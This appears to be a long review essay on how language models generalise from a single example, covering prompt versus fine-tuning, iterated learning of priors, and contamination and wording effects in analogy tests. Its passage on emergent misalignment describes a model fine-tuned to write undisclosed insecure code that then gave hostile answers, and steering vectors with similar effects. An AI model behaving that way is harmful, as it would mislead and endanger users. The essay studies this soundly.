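A model can generalise differently from the same information depending on whether it is in the prompt or the weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared the two cases. Each item had two features. AW and AX items had one label, BW items had another, and the test item was BX. A learner that uses the simplest rule labels items by their first feature alone, so it gives BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole items chooses each label half the time, because BX is equally similar to AX and BW.

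Small Transformers that had learned the labels during training followed the rule every time. Others were first trained to learn from examples in the prompt, in a way that favoured neither strategy. When they saw the labelled items only in the prompt, they chose the two labels equally often. But after training on sequences that required rules, the small Transformers also followed rules when learning from examples in the prompt.

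Chan and colleagues then gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a version of the task with colours and shapes as the features. It followed the rule more often than its general preference for colour or shape would explain. A 1-billion-parameter model hardly did so. The researchers suggest that natural language contains many patterns that depend on a few features, and that only large models learn them. They didn't train the language models on the same items, however, so the comparison between generalising from the prompt and generalising from the weights comes entirely from small networks.

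In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison with large pretrained models. They gave the models the same made-up facts, many rather than one, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models generally drew more flexible conclusions from facts in the prompt, for instance when a question reversed the relation stated in a fact. This fits Chan and colleagues' result for the largest language model, which had also learned from its pretraining how to use a prompt, though it looks like the opposite of what they found in small networks.

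The output layer again suggests why fine-tuning might struggle with reversals. Training on "Ann is taller than Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" after a context about Ann, but the reversed sentence, "Bob is shorter than Ann", needs "Ann" after a context about Bob. Both the word and the context differ, so little of the change carries over through this layer. When the original sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can attend to both names and use them in either order.

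Sun and colleagues also put their 1,320 texts in the prompt. The link between a keyword's surprise and its priming was much weaker than with fine-tuning, though it remained for some keywords, such as "electrician". But the prompt contained the text once, while fine-tuning presented it 20 times or more. The prompt also included instructions to accept the story as true and to expect strange consequences, which the training didn't. The weaker link could therefore be due to the number of exposures or the instructions, rather than to putting the text in the prompt. In Sobotka and colleagues' work on conflicting taxonomies, a prompt changed the grouping more easily than retraining did, which also suggests that prompting and training have different effects.

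### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A change can also spread much further than developers want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

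This was not a one-example experiment, and the gradient formula suggests why the number matters. To first order, training once on each of many examples changes the loss on another text b by

−η (g₁ · g_b + g₂ · g_b + g₃ · g_b + …)

Whatever the examples have in common contributes to every term and adds up, while their individual quirks partly cancel out. If the same example appears thousands of times, its quirks add up as fast as its more general features. We therefore expect the change to spread more broadly with 6,000 different examples than with one example shown 6,000 times. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained on fewer distinct examples for the same number of steps.

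A single example can still have broad effects if the experimenter changes something that acts on every text. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan (2025) left the weights unchanged and used steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to a model's internal activity. They adjusted each vector by gradient descent until the model gave a chosen kind of response to one prompt, whereas researchers usually calculate such vectors from many pairs of contrasting texts. They found that some of these vectors also worked on other prompts, and that vectors fitted to produce insecure code could lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

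This result fits the idea that the model groups insecure code with other harmful behaviour, since a vector fitted to one example of insecure code also produced other harmful answers. But the vector acts on every input, so some of the spread to unrelated answers comes from the method. Fitting a vector of the same length to a harmless response would show how much a vector of that size changes unrelated answers regardless of the response it was fitted to. A vector fitted to one prompt may also pick up features peculiar to that prompt. Repeating the procedure with other examples of insecure code would show whether they lead to the same harmful answers.

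## Estimating a prior by feeding a model its own answers

A one-example probe measures the product of a learner's prior and its likelihood. Iterated learning is meant to estimate the prior alone by turning the learner's answers into its next examples. The experimenter shows the model a small observation and asks for a hypothesis that could explain it. A program then randomly draws a new observation from that hypothesis and shows only this observation to a fresh copy of the model. Repeating this many times produces a chain of hypotheses.

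The method grew out of research on how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish ran chains of trials with people, where each response was used to create what the same person or another person saw next. Two problems with using people are that they remember earlier trials and differ from one another. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarises work showing that when learners with different biases share a chain, the results tend to reflect the stronger bias. Using a language model avoids both problems, because every new conversation starts with the same weights and no memory of the last one.

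### Why the chain settles on the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that the chain converges to the prior under two main assumptions. Each learner must sample from its posterior, so it gives a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.3 in 30 per cent of cases. The program must also draw each observation d with the probability p(d | h) that the learner assumes.

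Suppose that at some step the hypotheses already follow the prior. The next observation then has the probability

p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), over all hypotheses h

and the next learner gives hypothesis h with the probability

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h), over all observations d

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second works because the probabilities of all observations under h add up to 1. A chain that follows the prior therefore continues to follow it. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards the prior, provided it can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The prior affects every step of the chain, while the first observation enters only once.

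For example, let h₁ have a prior of 0.9 and h₂ a prior of 0.1. Each observation is either A or B. The probability of A is 0.8 under h₁ and 0.4 under h₂, so the probability of B is 0.2 and 0.6. The posterior of h₁ is then

after A: 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04) ≈ 0.947

after B: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75

A learner that samples gives h₁ with the following probabilities, depending on the hypothesis before it:

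after h₁: 0.8 × 0.947 + 0.2 × 0.75 ≈ 0.908

after h₂: 0.4 × 0.947 + 0.6 × 0.75 ≈ 0.829

If 90 per cent of chains are at h₁, the share at the next step is still 0.9 × 0.908 + 0.1 × 0.829 = 0.9. If all chains start at h₂, 83 per cent are at h₁ after one step and 89 per cent after two. Larger observations would slow this convergence, because each learner would usually recover the previous hypothesis, but they wouldn't change the long-run share.

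### Learners that always give the likeliest hypothesis

A learner that always chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior chooses h₁ whether it sees A or B. Its chain never leaves h₁, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that its prior for h₁ is 1. The table shows the results of such a learner's chain for other priors.

| Prior of h₁ | Answer after A | Answer after B | Long-run share of h₁ |
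|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | h₂ | h₂ | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 3/4 | h₁ | h₂ | 2/3 |
| Above 3/4 | h₁ | h₁ | 1 |

The chain can give only three results, whatever the prior. In the middle row, it leaves h₁ with probability 0.2 and returns with probability 0.4, so it spends twice as long at h₁ as at h₂. In Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages, a wide range of priors likewise led to exactly the same long-run result.

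A chain of such learners can also make a weak preference look absolute, since a prior of 0.76 leads to h₁ every time. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, use this amplification to explain how weak biases in individual learners could produce strong regularities across languages. Amplification also occurs when researchers train new networks at each step instead of prompting a fixed model. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 generations of ten small networks, which started with random quantifiers (words like "most") and ended with more monotone ones. Amplification is useful for explaining languages, but it means the end of a chain can overstate a single learner's bias.

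### The likelihood still has to be right

The second assumption, about how the program draws observations, matters just as much. Learners A and B from the first section respond identically to any single number, although A follows the size principle and B ignores the size of a set. A chain with one number per step uses only these responses, so it converges to the same distribution for both learners. If the program draws each number at random from the chosen set, that distribution is A's prior, which gives each of the six hypotheses a probability of one sixth. This is a bad estimate of B's prior, which gave "16 alone" a probability of 0.70. Iterated learning can therefore separate the prior from the likelihood only if the experimenter already knows the likelihood.

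### Sentences from BERT

In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) used a related method called serial reproduction, in which each learner reproduces an item instead of stating a hypothesis. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932, and it works like the game of Telephone, where a message changes as it passes from person to person. Yamakoshi and colleagues started with a sentence, hid one randomly chosen token and replaced it with a token sampled from BERT's probabilities for the gap. They repeated this for tens of thousands of rounds.

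The sampling assumption holds here because the program draws each token from BERT's probabilities. But BERT learned to fill each gap separately, so its probabilities for different gaps may not be consistent with any single distribution over sentences. Earlier mathematical work showed that choosing the gap at random still leads to one well-defined distribution.

The chains could also get stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to change any of the three words while the other two remained, and some chains repeated a sentence for 5,000 rounds. To prevent this, the researchers gave each chain a one in a thousand chance per round of restarting from a fully hidden sentence. They also discarded the first 1,000 rounds and then kept one sentence every 500 rounds.

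The resulting sentences resembled BERT's training text. Across 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens each, word frequency ranks correlated at 0.75 with those in the training text, although BERT slightly overproduced nouns and underproduced verbs and prepositions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated short sentences from the chains about 10 points less natural than sentences from Wikipedia. One odd sentence was "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

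In this study, "prior" means the probability of a whole sentence before any context, so the chains don't show which of two rules BERT would be more likely to follow after an example. With models that write from left to right, an experimenter can sample sentences directly, without a chain.

### What GPT-4 expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied iterated learning to GPT-4. They chose tasks for which psychologists had already used the same method to estimate people's priors. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1, so the model drew each token according to its own probabilities.

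| Task | Observation in each step | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a cause | Gene activity in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and 16 not exposed | Expected activity in 100 fragments of each kind |
| Bias of a coin | Ten coin flips | Expected heads in 100 flips |
| Everyday quantities | One number, such as a man's current age | The total, such as his lifespan |

GPT-4 saw a single example at each step only for the six everyday quantities: lifespans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. For all six, the most common answers in GPT-4's final distribution matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, most of all for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 judged more accurately. GPT-4's priors for causes and coins also looked similar to people's, but Zhu and Griffiths could only compare these by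 eye because the human results existed only as published graphs.

They also tested whether the estimated prior for causes could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions with 8, 16 or 32 fragments per group. When the protein switched the gene on, the predictions of a Bayesian model with this prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all causal strengths as equally likely. When the protein blocked the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the model with the estimated prior had a slightly larger average error (0.27 compared with 0.26). These gains are small, so the test only modestly supports the estimated prior.

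The lifespan task shows how the wrong likelihood can distort an estimate. The program chose each new age uniformly between 1 and the last predicted lifespan. For the proof to apply, GPT-4 would have to assume that a man with lifespan h is equally likely to be encountered at any age up to h, with probability 1/h for each age. This assumption is the size principle applied to intervals. But the prompt asked about a random man of a given age, and the correct answer depends only on how long men who reach that age live.

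Suppose half of all men die at 40 and half at 80. A learner that knows this will answer 40 and 80 equally often for a man of 30, and will always answer 80 for a man of 60. After an answer of 40, the next answer is 80 half the time. After an answer of 80, the next age is below 40 half the time, so the next answer is 40 a quarter of the time. In the long run, two thirds of the chain's answers are therefore 80, although only half of men live that long. In general, such a chain weights each lifespan by its length. The error is small when most values are close together, as with real lifespans, but it could be large for film earnings.

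Zhu and Griffiths also used the method for questions without a known human prior. The median years in GPT-4's final answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. In the AI chains, each prompt gave a year for human-level AI, which the program drew uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's previous answer for superhuman AI. The medians therefore depend on this sampling rule as well as on what GPT-4 had learned.

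### The coin that always lands heads

In the coin task, GPT-4's chains drifted until most of the final answers were close to 0 or 100 heads. If these answers reflected its prior, GPT-4 would expect nearly every coin to land on one side almost every time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a learner with no such belief can produce the same result.

Their learner copies the proportion it last saw. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 heads in 100, and the program then flips a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The next ten flips might include eight heads, or six, so the proportion changes randomly from step to step. Once it reaches zero or ten heads, it can never change again. About 60 per cent of chains that start at five heads are stuck at one of the two ends after 12 steps. The histogram has a peak at each end because the program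 repeatedly draws small samples. The same could happen with people who copy proportions, so similar graphs for people and GPT-4 don't establish that they share a prior.

Even at temperature 1, a model can give the same number nearly every time if it assigns that number almost all the probability. Its answers can be samples from the posterior only if they vary as much as the posterior does. Newer models may be further from meeting this condition, given how little Claude Opus's repeated answers varied in CogGym.

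Cui and Yu proposed starting the chains from different observations as a test. A learner that samples from its posterior should reach the same distribution from every start. With the copying learner, the share of chains that end at all heads equals the starting proportion of heads, so 30 per cent of chains that start with three heads in ten end at all heads.

They ran this test on six models. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on the starting point and closely matched the copying learner's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku reached a bell-shaped distribution around one half from every starting point, while Llama-3.1-70B settled on distributions with fewer heads. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at all heads. Gemma-2-2B avoided predicting all heads instead. In the lifespan task, all six models reached similar distributions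 from every starting point. GPT-4 was not among the models tested, so it is unclear whether its coin results reflect a prior or copying.

If the chains have run for long enough, a model that fails this test isn't sampling from a posterior in the way the method requires. But a model can also pass without sampling this way. In the two-hypothesis example, the learner that always gives the most likely hypothesis reaches h₁ from any start, so it passes even though the resulting estimate is wrong. GPT-4o also passed in the coin task, although Cui and Yu suggest that it answers almost deterministically except after extreme observations. A model that answered 80 for every man under 80 would pass the lifespan test too. Researchers could detect such a model by asking about the same age many times and checking whether its answers vary as much as real lifespans do.

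Chains of text can also depend on the starting text. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. Whether the output ended up repeating a small set of sentences or kept changing depended on the temperature and the first sentence.

### Solving for the prior directly

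If an experimenter can read a model's probabilities, a chain may be unnecessary. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is an addition when written in log odds:

log odds after the example = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, the log odds of h₁ after A are ln(0.947/0.053), or 2.89. Subtracting the log likelihood ratio, ln(0.8/0.4) or 0.69, gives prior log odds of 2.20. After B, the log odds are 1.10 and the log likelihood ratio is −1.10, so the prior log odds are again 2.20. This corresponds to odds of nine to one, or a prior of 0.9.

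Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, extend this calculation to many prompts and more than two answers. They assume that all the prompts share one prior, that the experimenter knows how strongly each prompt favours each answer, and that the rest is noise. They also add a mild pull towards equal probabilities. They find the best estimate by gradient descent, but for their equation one can also write it down directly:

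u = Σ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

Here yᵢ is the model's log odds on prompt i, δᵢ is the evidence in that prompt, m is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets the strength of the pull. With 200 prompts and τ and σ² both 1, the divisor is 201, so the result is almost exactly the average log odds after removing the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known prior over 26 answers. Their prompts contained evidence favouring answers 12 or 18. The method recovered the prior closely, while a plain average of the outputs leaned towards 12 and 18. However, the researchers generated the data from the same equation that the method assumes, and supplied the correct evidence. The test therefore shows that the method can solve the equation, but not whether a language model follows it.

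They then gave three small models 200 random strings of letters, described each as text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, and asked how far the alphabet had been shifted. Random strings provide no evidence for any particular shift on average, so any overall preference must come from the model. The two Gemma 3 models concentrated their probability on a few small shifts, and the larger one, with 4 billion parameters, strongly preferred a single shift. The researchers suggest that this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely. A model that tended to answer "3" to any question about a number would produce the same result, so the result doesn't show that the preference is specific to ciphers.

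The main experiment used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues used only questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. A question might mention a young and an old person and ask which was forgetful. The researchers sorted the options into those that fit the stereotype, those that go against it and "unknown", and estimated a separate prior for each of six topics, including age, disability and religion.

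On such questions, BBQ's own score in effect subtracts the share of answers against the stereotype from the share of stereotyped ones. A model that gives 50 per cent stereotyped answers, 30 per cent against the stereotype and 20 per cent "unknown" gets the same score as one that gives 25, 5 and 70 per cent, although the first guesses far more often. The larger Gemma model had similar scores for disability and religion, but on disability it rarely chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both other answers. On religion it mostly chose "unknown", and its remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model often split its probability evenly between the two unsupported answers, which gives a score near zero even though the model is guessing.

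These distinctions are useful, but the Bayesian part of the method contributes little to them. Cheng and colleagues treated the evidence as equal for all answers in both experiments with language models, so δᵢ was zero and the estimate was essentially the average log odds of the answers. Reporting the average probability of each of the three answers would have shown much the same contrast. The narrow error margins mean the researchers measured this average precisely, not that all questions about disability share one prior or that none contains a clue.

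### A chain or a single pattern?

A generalisation pattern, a chain and the direct calculation all use the same kind of response, but they require different assumptions and fail in different ways.

| Method | Assumptions needed to estimate a prior | Queries in one study | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation pattern after one example | A list of hypotheses and a known likelihood | 1,000 for each set of example numbers (Bazigaran and Sohn) | Mistaking caution or the likelihood for a prior |
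| Chain | The same likelihood for program and learner, sampling from the posterior, and enough steps | 1,200 steps per task (Zhu and Griffiths) | Mistaking an effect of the repetition for a prior |
| Direct calculation | Known evidence in every prompt and one shared prior | 200 prompts for the cipher (Cheng and colleagues) | Mistaking a constant answering habit for a prior |

The 1,200 steps yield only 100 independent draws from the final distribution, one per chain. If a hypothesis has a true prior of 0.9, an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of 0.03. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 would probably not appear in the 100 draws.

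If each step in a chain is a response to a single example, the chain can't contain more information than the complete set of one-example patterns. In the two-hypothesis case, an experimenter who knows the probabilities after A and after B can calculate the chain's final distribution without running it. Chains are useful when there are too many possible examples to test each one, or when the model gives answers but not probabilities.

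Separate patterns can also reveal that a model violates the assumptions. Suppose a model gives h₁ a probability of 0.947 after A, as before, but 0.95 after B. The first answer implies a prior of 0.9 and the second a prior of 0.98, so the model can't be applying Bayes' rule with the assumed likelihoods. A chain on the same model would settle at about 0.95 from any starting point and wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

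Another check is to change a model's expectations and see whether the estimate changes to match. Akata and colleagues inferred which functions Qwen-3 models expected, and also trained these models on smooth functions. After this training, the models' predictions fitted smooth functions much better, as they should if the method tracks what a model expects. Neither Zhu and Griffiths nor Cheng and colleagues report a comparable test on a language model.

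## What else can produce the same pattern: contamination and wording

A model may give the answers that a concept predicts because the wording of the question pushes it towards them, or because of contamination, which means that the training text contains the test, its answers or close copies. The most obvious case is a copy of the exact item, such as a web page that prints the number game with 16 as its example. Papers and lecture notes also discuss well-known tests, so the training text may describe which answers people give, and why, without containing the exact item.

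Invented words can be contaminated too. Psychologists have used "wug" since 1958 and "dax" for decades, and their papers describe how people extend these words. "DAX" is also Germany's main share index, and "Blick" is German for "glance".

Ordinary text can also make an answer likely without mentioning any test. The numbers 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 often appear in sequence, so a model might accept 32 after seeing 16 only because 32 often follows 16 in text. Writing a new test item with these numbers doesn't help, because the sequence is just as common in ordinary text.

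### Letter strings

Suppose abc becomes abd, and you have to change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But ijd also fits, if the rule is "replace the last letter with d", and so does ijk, if the rule is "replace every c with d". Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles to study analogy in a simple setting. They are one-example probes, since the solver sees one string change and has to extend the change to another.

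In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the rule they judged to be the abstract one. Critics objected that similar puzzles might be online. In the first version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) said they had written many of the items from scratch, including one that asks what "cold cool warm" becomes if p q r becomes p q s. GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen the answers to new items in training, but it had certainly seen the alphabet. If abcd becomes abcde, a model can turn ijkl into ijklm just by continuing the alphabet from memory.

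In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically, by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. They printed the new alphabet in each prompt and compared three OpenAI models with about 260 people.

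On the simplest problems, where the two strings differ only in their letters, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell most with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of these problems, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, where people also did badly.

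These averages probably understate the effect of a new alphabet, because some items have the same answer in the new alphabet as in the ordinary one. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's prompts, b and u have swapped places, aucd changes to auce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. The answer is ijkm in both alphabets.

Unfamiliar symbols alone don't seem to be the problem. Lewis and Mitchell also replaced digits with symbols in a set of number grids, leaving out the grids that depend on numerical order. GPT-4's accuracy was 79 per cent with symbols and 81 per cent with digits. The models therefore struggled when they had to use an unfamiliar order, as we would expect if their success on the original puzzles relied on the ordinary alphabet.

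### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offer another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 solved only 21.7 per cent of their shuffled problems, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. That version solved 22.5 per cent when the researchers told it not to use code, so the improvement came from using code. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right in 10.8 per cent of cases, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

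Lewis and Mitchell object that a solver doesn't need to count, because it only has to know which letter comes next. In their new alphabets, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly in 97 per cent of cases where letters had moved.

Both findings can be true, because the two checks test different steps. To solve the problem, a model has to recognise that the new letter in the example comes straight after the old one, then find the letter that comes after the last one in the target. Lewis and Mitchell's check tests only whether the model can find a neighbour once it knows the relation, which it can do by searching the printed alphabet and copying the next letter. Asking for the distance between two letters is closer to testing whether the model recognises the relation, and a model that fails at this can't infer the rule from the example. But the model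 also has to give a number, which could be avoided by asking whether one letter comes straight after another.

GPT-4's success with code makes it hard to argue that it was only repeating answers it had read, but familiar sequences may still have helped. The code turned one shuffled problem into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, which uses a sequence as familiar as the alphabet. Webb and colleagues accept this and point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. Lewis and Mitchell note that code helped less with putting letters in order or correcting a misplaced one, because numbers are less useful there.

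Accuracy also doesn't measure which rule a model prefers. Suppose fghi becomes fghj and the target is efgh. A solver who answers efgj has replaced the last letter with j, which fits the example. GPT-4 followed a valid rule of this kind in 38 per cent of its errors, about the same share as people. Reporting these answers separately for each alphabet would show whether an unfamiliar alphabet changes the preferred rule or only makes the usual one harder to apply.

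### Later models

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compares 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, on the same puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of ten symbols. The children and adults applied the rules to the new alphabets, but the models did not. Llama-3.1 70B shows a similar decline in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), where its accuracy with one solved example in the prompt fell as more letters moved.

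Familiarity with the ordinary alphabet may also explain why models learn some rules more easily than others. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models mostly learned to replace the last letter with its successor after two examples, but had more trouble replacing the first letter with its predecessor. Gemma got the changed letter right in only 23.6 per cent of these predecessor cases, but always got the unchanged final letter right. The alphabet appears in text forwards far more often than backwards, which could produce this gap. However, the predecessor rule also requires the model to write the changed letter first. Testing models on replacing the first letter with its successor, or the last with its predecessor, would separate the effect of direction from that of position.

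Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also fail on altered tests. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on text versions of a visual pattern test. Its accuracy fell from 86.6 per cent on the original to 17.0 per cent on a version with longer inputs, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures show. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent. These changes make the test harder as well as less familiar, so the drop doesn't measure contamination.

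No published study appears to report letter-string results for the leading models of 2026. Many of these models reason at length or run code by default, so we can't assume they share GPT-4's weakness.

### A hedgehog that was not new

In many experiments, researchers assume that the model has never seen the word they introduce. In 2022 Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky tested that assumption with COGS, a set of sentences that a model has to translate into logical formulas. The training set contains "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as part of the subject, and the test uses it as part of the object. T5, a Google model pretrained on about a trillion tokens, did well on this part of the test, but its pretraining data surely contained many sentences in which someone saw or liked a hedgehog.

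Kim and colleagues replaced such words with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these didn't occur in T5's pretraining text. In another version, they added new tokens to the vocabulary. They then fine-tuned T5 for about 400 passes over the training set, so it saw each new word hundreds of times, but always in the same sentence. They also tested the new words in their original role, to see whether the model could use them at all. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

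| Word | Same role as in training | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real word | 97 | 96 |
| Invented string | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New token, random embedding | 79 | 37 |
| New token, average of existing embeddings | 38 | 7 |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the old one, so the fall from 96 per cent to under 80 comes from trouble with unfamiliar strings in general rather than with the new role. With random embeddings, accuracy was 42 points lower in the new role, so the model had learned to use the word in one role without extending it to the other. Most studies report only accuracy in the new role, which would not distinguish these two problems.

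*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms the main finding. Replacing the words sharply reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

New tokens may also make a pretrained model look worse than it is. With new tokens, a small T5 model scored 75 per cent on the whole test without pretraining, 79 per cent after pretraining on 100 million tokens, 72 per cent after one billion, and 28 per cent after full pretraining. The pretrained weights were probably poorly suited to an embedding unlike any they had processed before, since pretraining can hardly have removed the ability to translate sentences. The choice of starting embedding also mattered in the experiments with BERT.

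### What the remedies leave open

A new token guarantees that the model has never seen the word, but only an experimenter who can change the model's vocabulary can add one. For an experimenter who can only use prompts, the best substitute is an invented string, which the model splits into familiar pieces. Such strings need checking in more than one language, because a string invented in one may be a real word in another. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced verbs like "manage" with pseudo-words, including "blicke", which is German for "glances", and concluded that pretraining data had not affected its results.

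An invented domain, such as a symbol alphabet or a made-up family of creatures, avoids using an item that has already been published and discussed. The domain can still resemble something familiar, as the shuffled letters did once GPT-4 had numbered them. It can also add new difficulties, so people should take the same test, and the model should show that it can use the domain when told the rule.

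If a model's training text is public, as it is for Pythia and OLMo, experimenters can search it for the test puzzles. Outsiders can't do this when developers publish only the weights, as with Mixtral-8x7B. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated Webb and colleagues' experiments with Mixtral-8x7B and reproduced the main effects for the number grids. Other researchers can keep testing this model, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell had finished testing it.

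Searching the training text for exact strings misses paraphrases and translations. Searching by meaning finds more but makes mistakes. The language model that Mun and colleagues used to sort passages agreed with people in 83 per cent of the cases they checked. Finding a passage also doesn't show that the tested model used it. The evidence would be stronger if that model gave the expected answer mainly for items its training text covers.

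In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues made this kind of comparison with models that match pictures to captions. They sorted test items by how many of their object-property combinations had occurred in training. On artificial data, accuracy fell steadily as that number fell.

The most direct test is to train a model without the suspected text. Sobotka and colleagues did this on a small scale. When they removed the shared properties of their invented entities, the generalisation disappeared. Testing a natural concept this way would mean removing every passage that could teach it, even indirectly, and pretraining again. This is affordable only for small models, and a large model might need less text to learn the same thing.

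### Changes in wording

Even a model that has never seen the test can respond to features of the prompt that are unrelated to the concept. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing and the punctuation between fields, and found that one Llama 2 model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points. This was the largest gap they found, not a typical one, and the models are now old, but it showed that a result from one layout may not hold for another.

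When a prompt contains several examples, their order can also affect the answer. A one-example prompt avoids that problem, but the order of the answer options can still matter. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was more analogous to a third. It chose correctly for all 18 sets of stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in both orders. Averaging the two orders gives GPT-4 a score of 86 per cent, which is above the human score but hides the effect of order.

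Lewis and Mitchell also rewrote the correct stories so that their sentences no longer ran parallel to those of the original. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent, and people's fell from 78 to 70 per cent. The test used only 18 stories, so GPT-4's larger drop doesn't show that it is more sensitive to paraphrasing than people are.

Moving the gap in the number grids had a larger effect. GPT-4 filled it correctly in 81 per cent of the original grids, where the gap was always in the bottom right corner, and in 48 per cent when the gap could be anywhere. People did slightly better with the new positions. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so it had not misread the grid. When the gap comes last, filling it means continuing the text, which is what a model learns to do in pretraining.

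Asking GPT-4 to reason first improved its results on the shuffled alphabet, but Webb and colleagues found that they were still well below those of people and of the version with code. In a one-example probe, reasoning also changes what the experimenter measures. A model that lists possible rules and then settles on one may give its final answer a probability near 1, even if it was close to choosing another rule. To measure the spread of answers, the experimenter has to repeat the whole process many times and count how often each answer appears.

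Chat training can also affect the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the original letter strings, and Lewis and Mitchell suggest that training beyond plain text prediction may be responsible. The version of GPT-4 with code sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain, and Webb and colleagues asked again until it answered. Asking again makes sense in a test of ability, but uncertainty is reasonable after a single example, so a probe should record how often the model refuses for this reason.

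Whether we read probabilities or text may matter less. Mun and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to features of a category with a language model's judgements of text that the same models wrote freely, and found a rank correlation of 0.88. They tested only base models, which have had no chat training, so we can't assume the same agreement for a chat model that has learned to write cautiously.

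### When the answer stays the same

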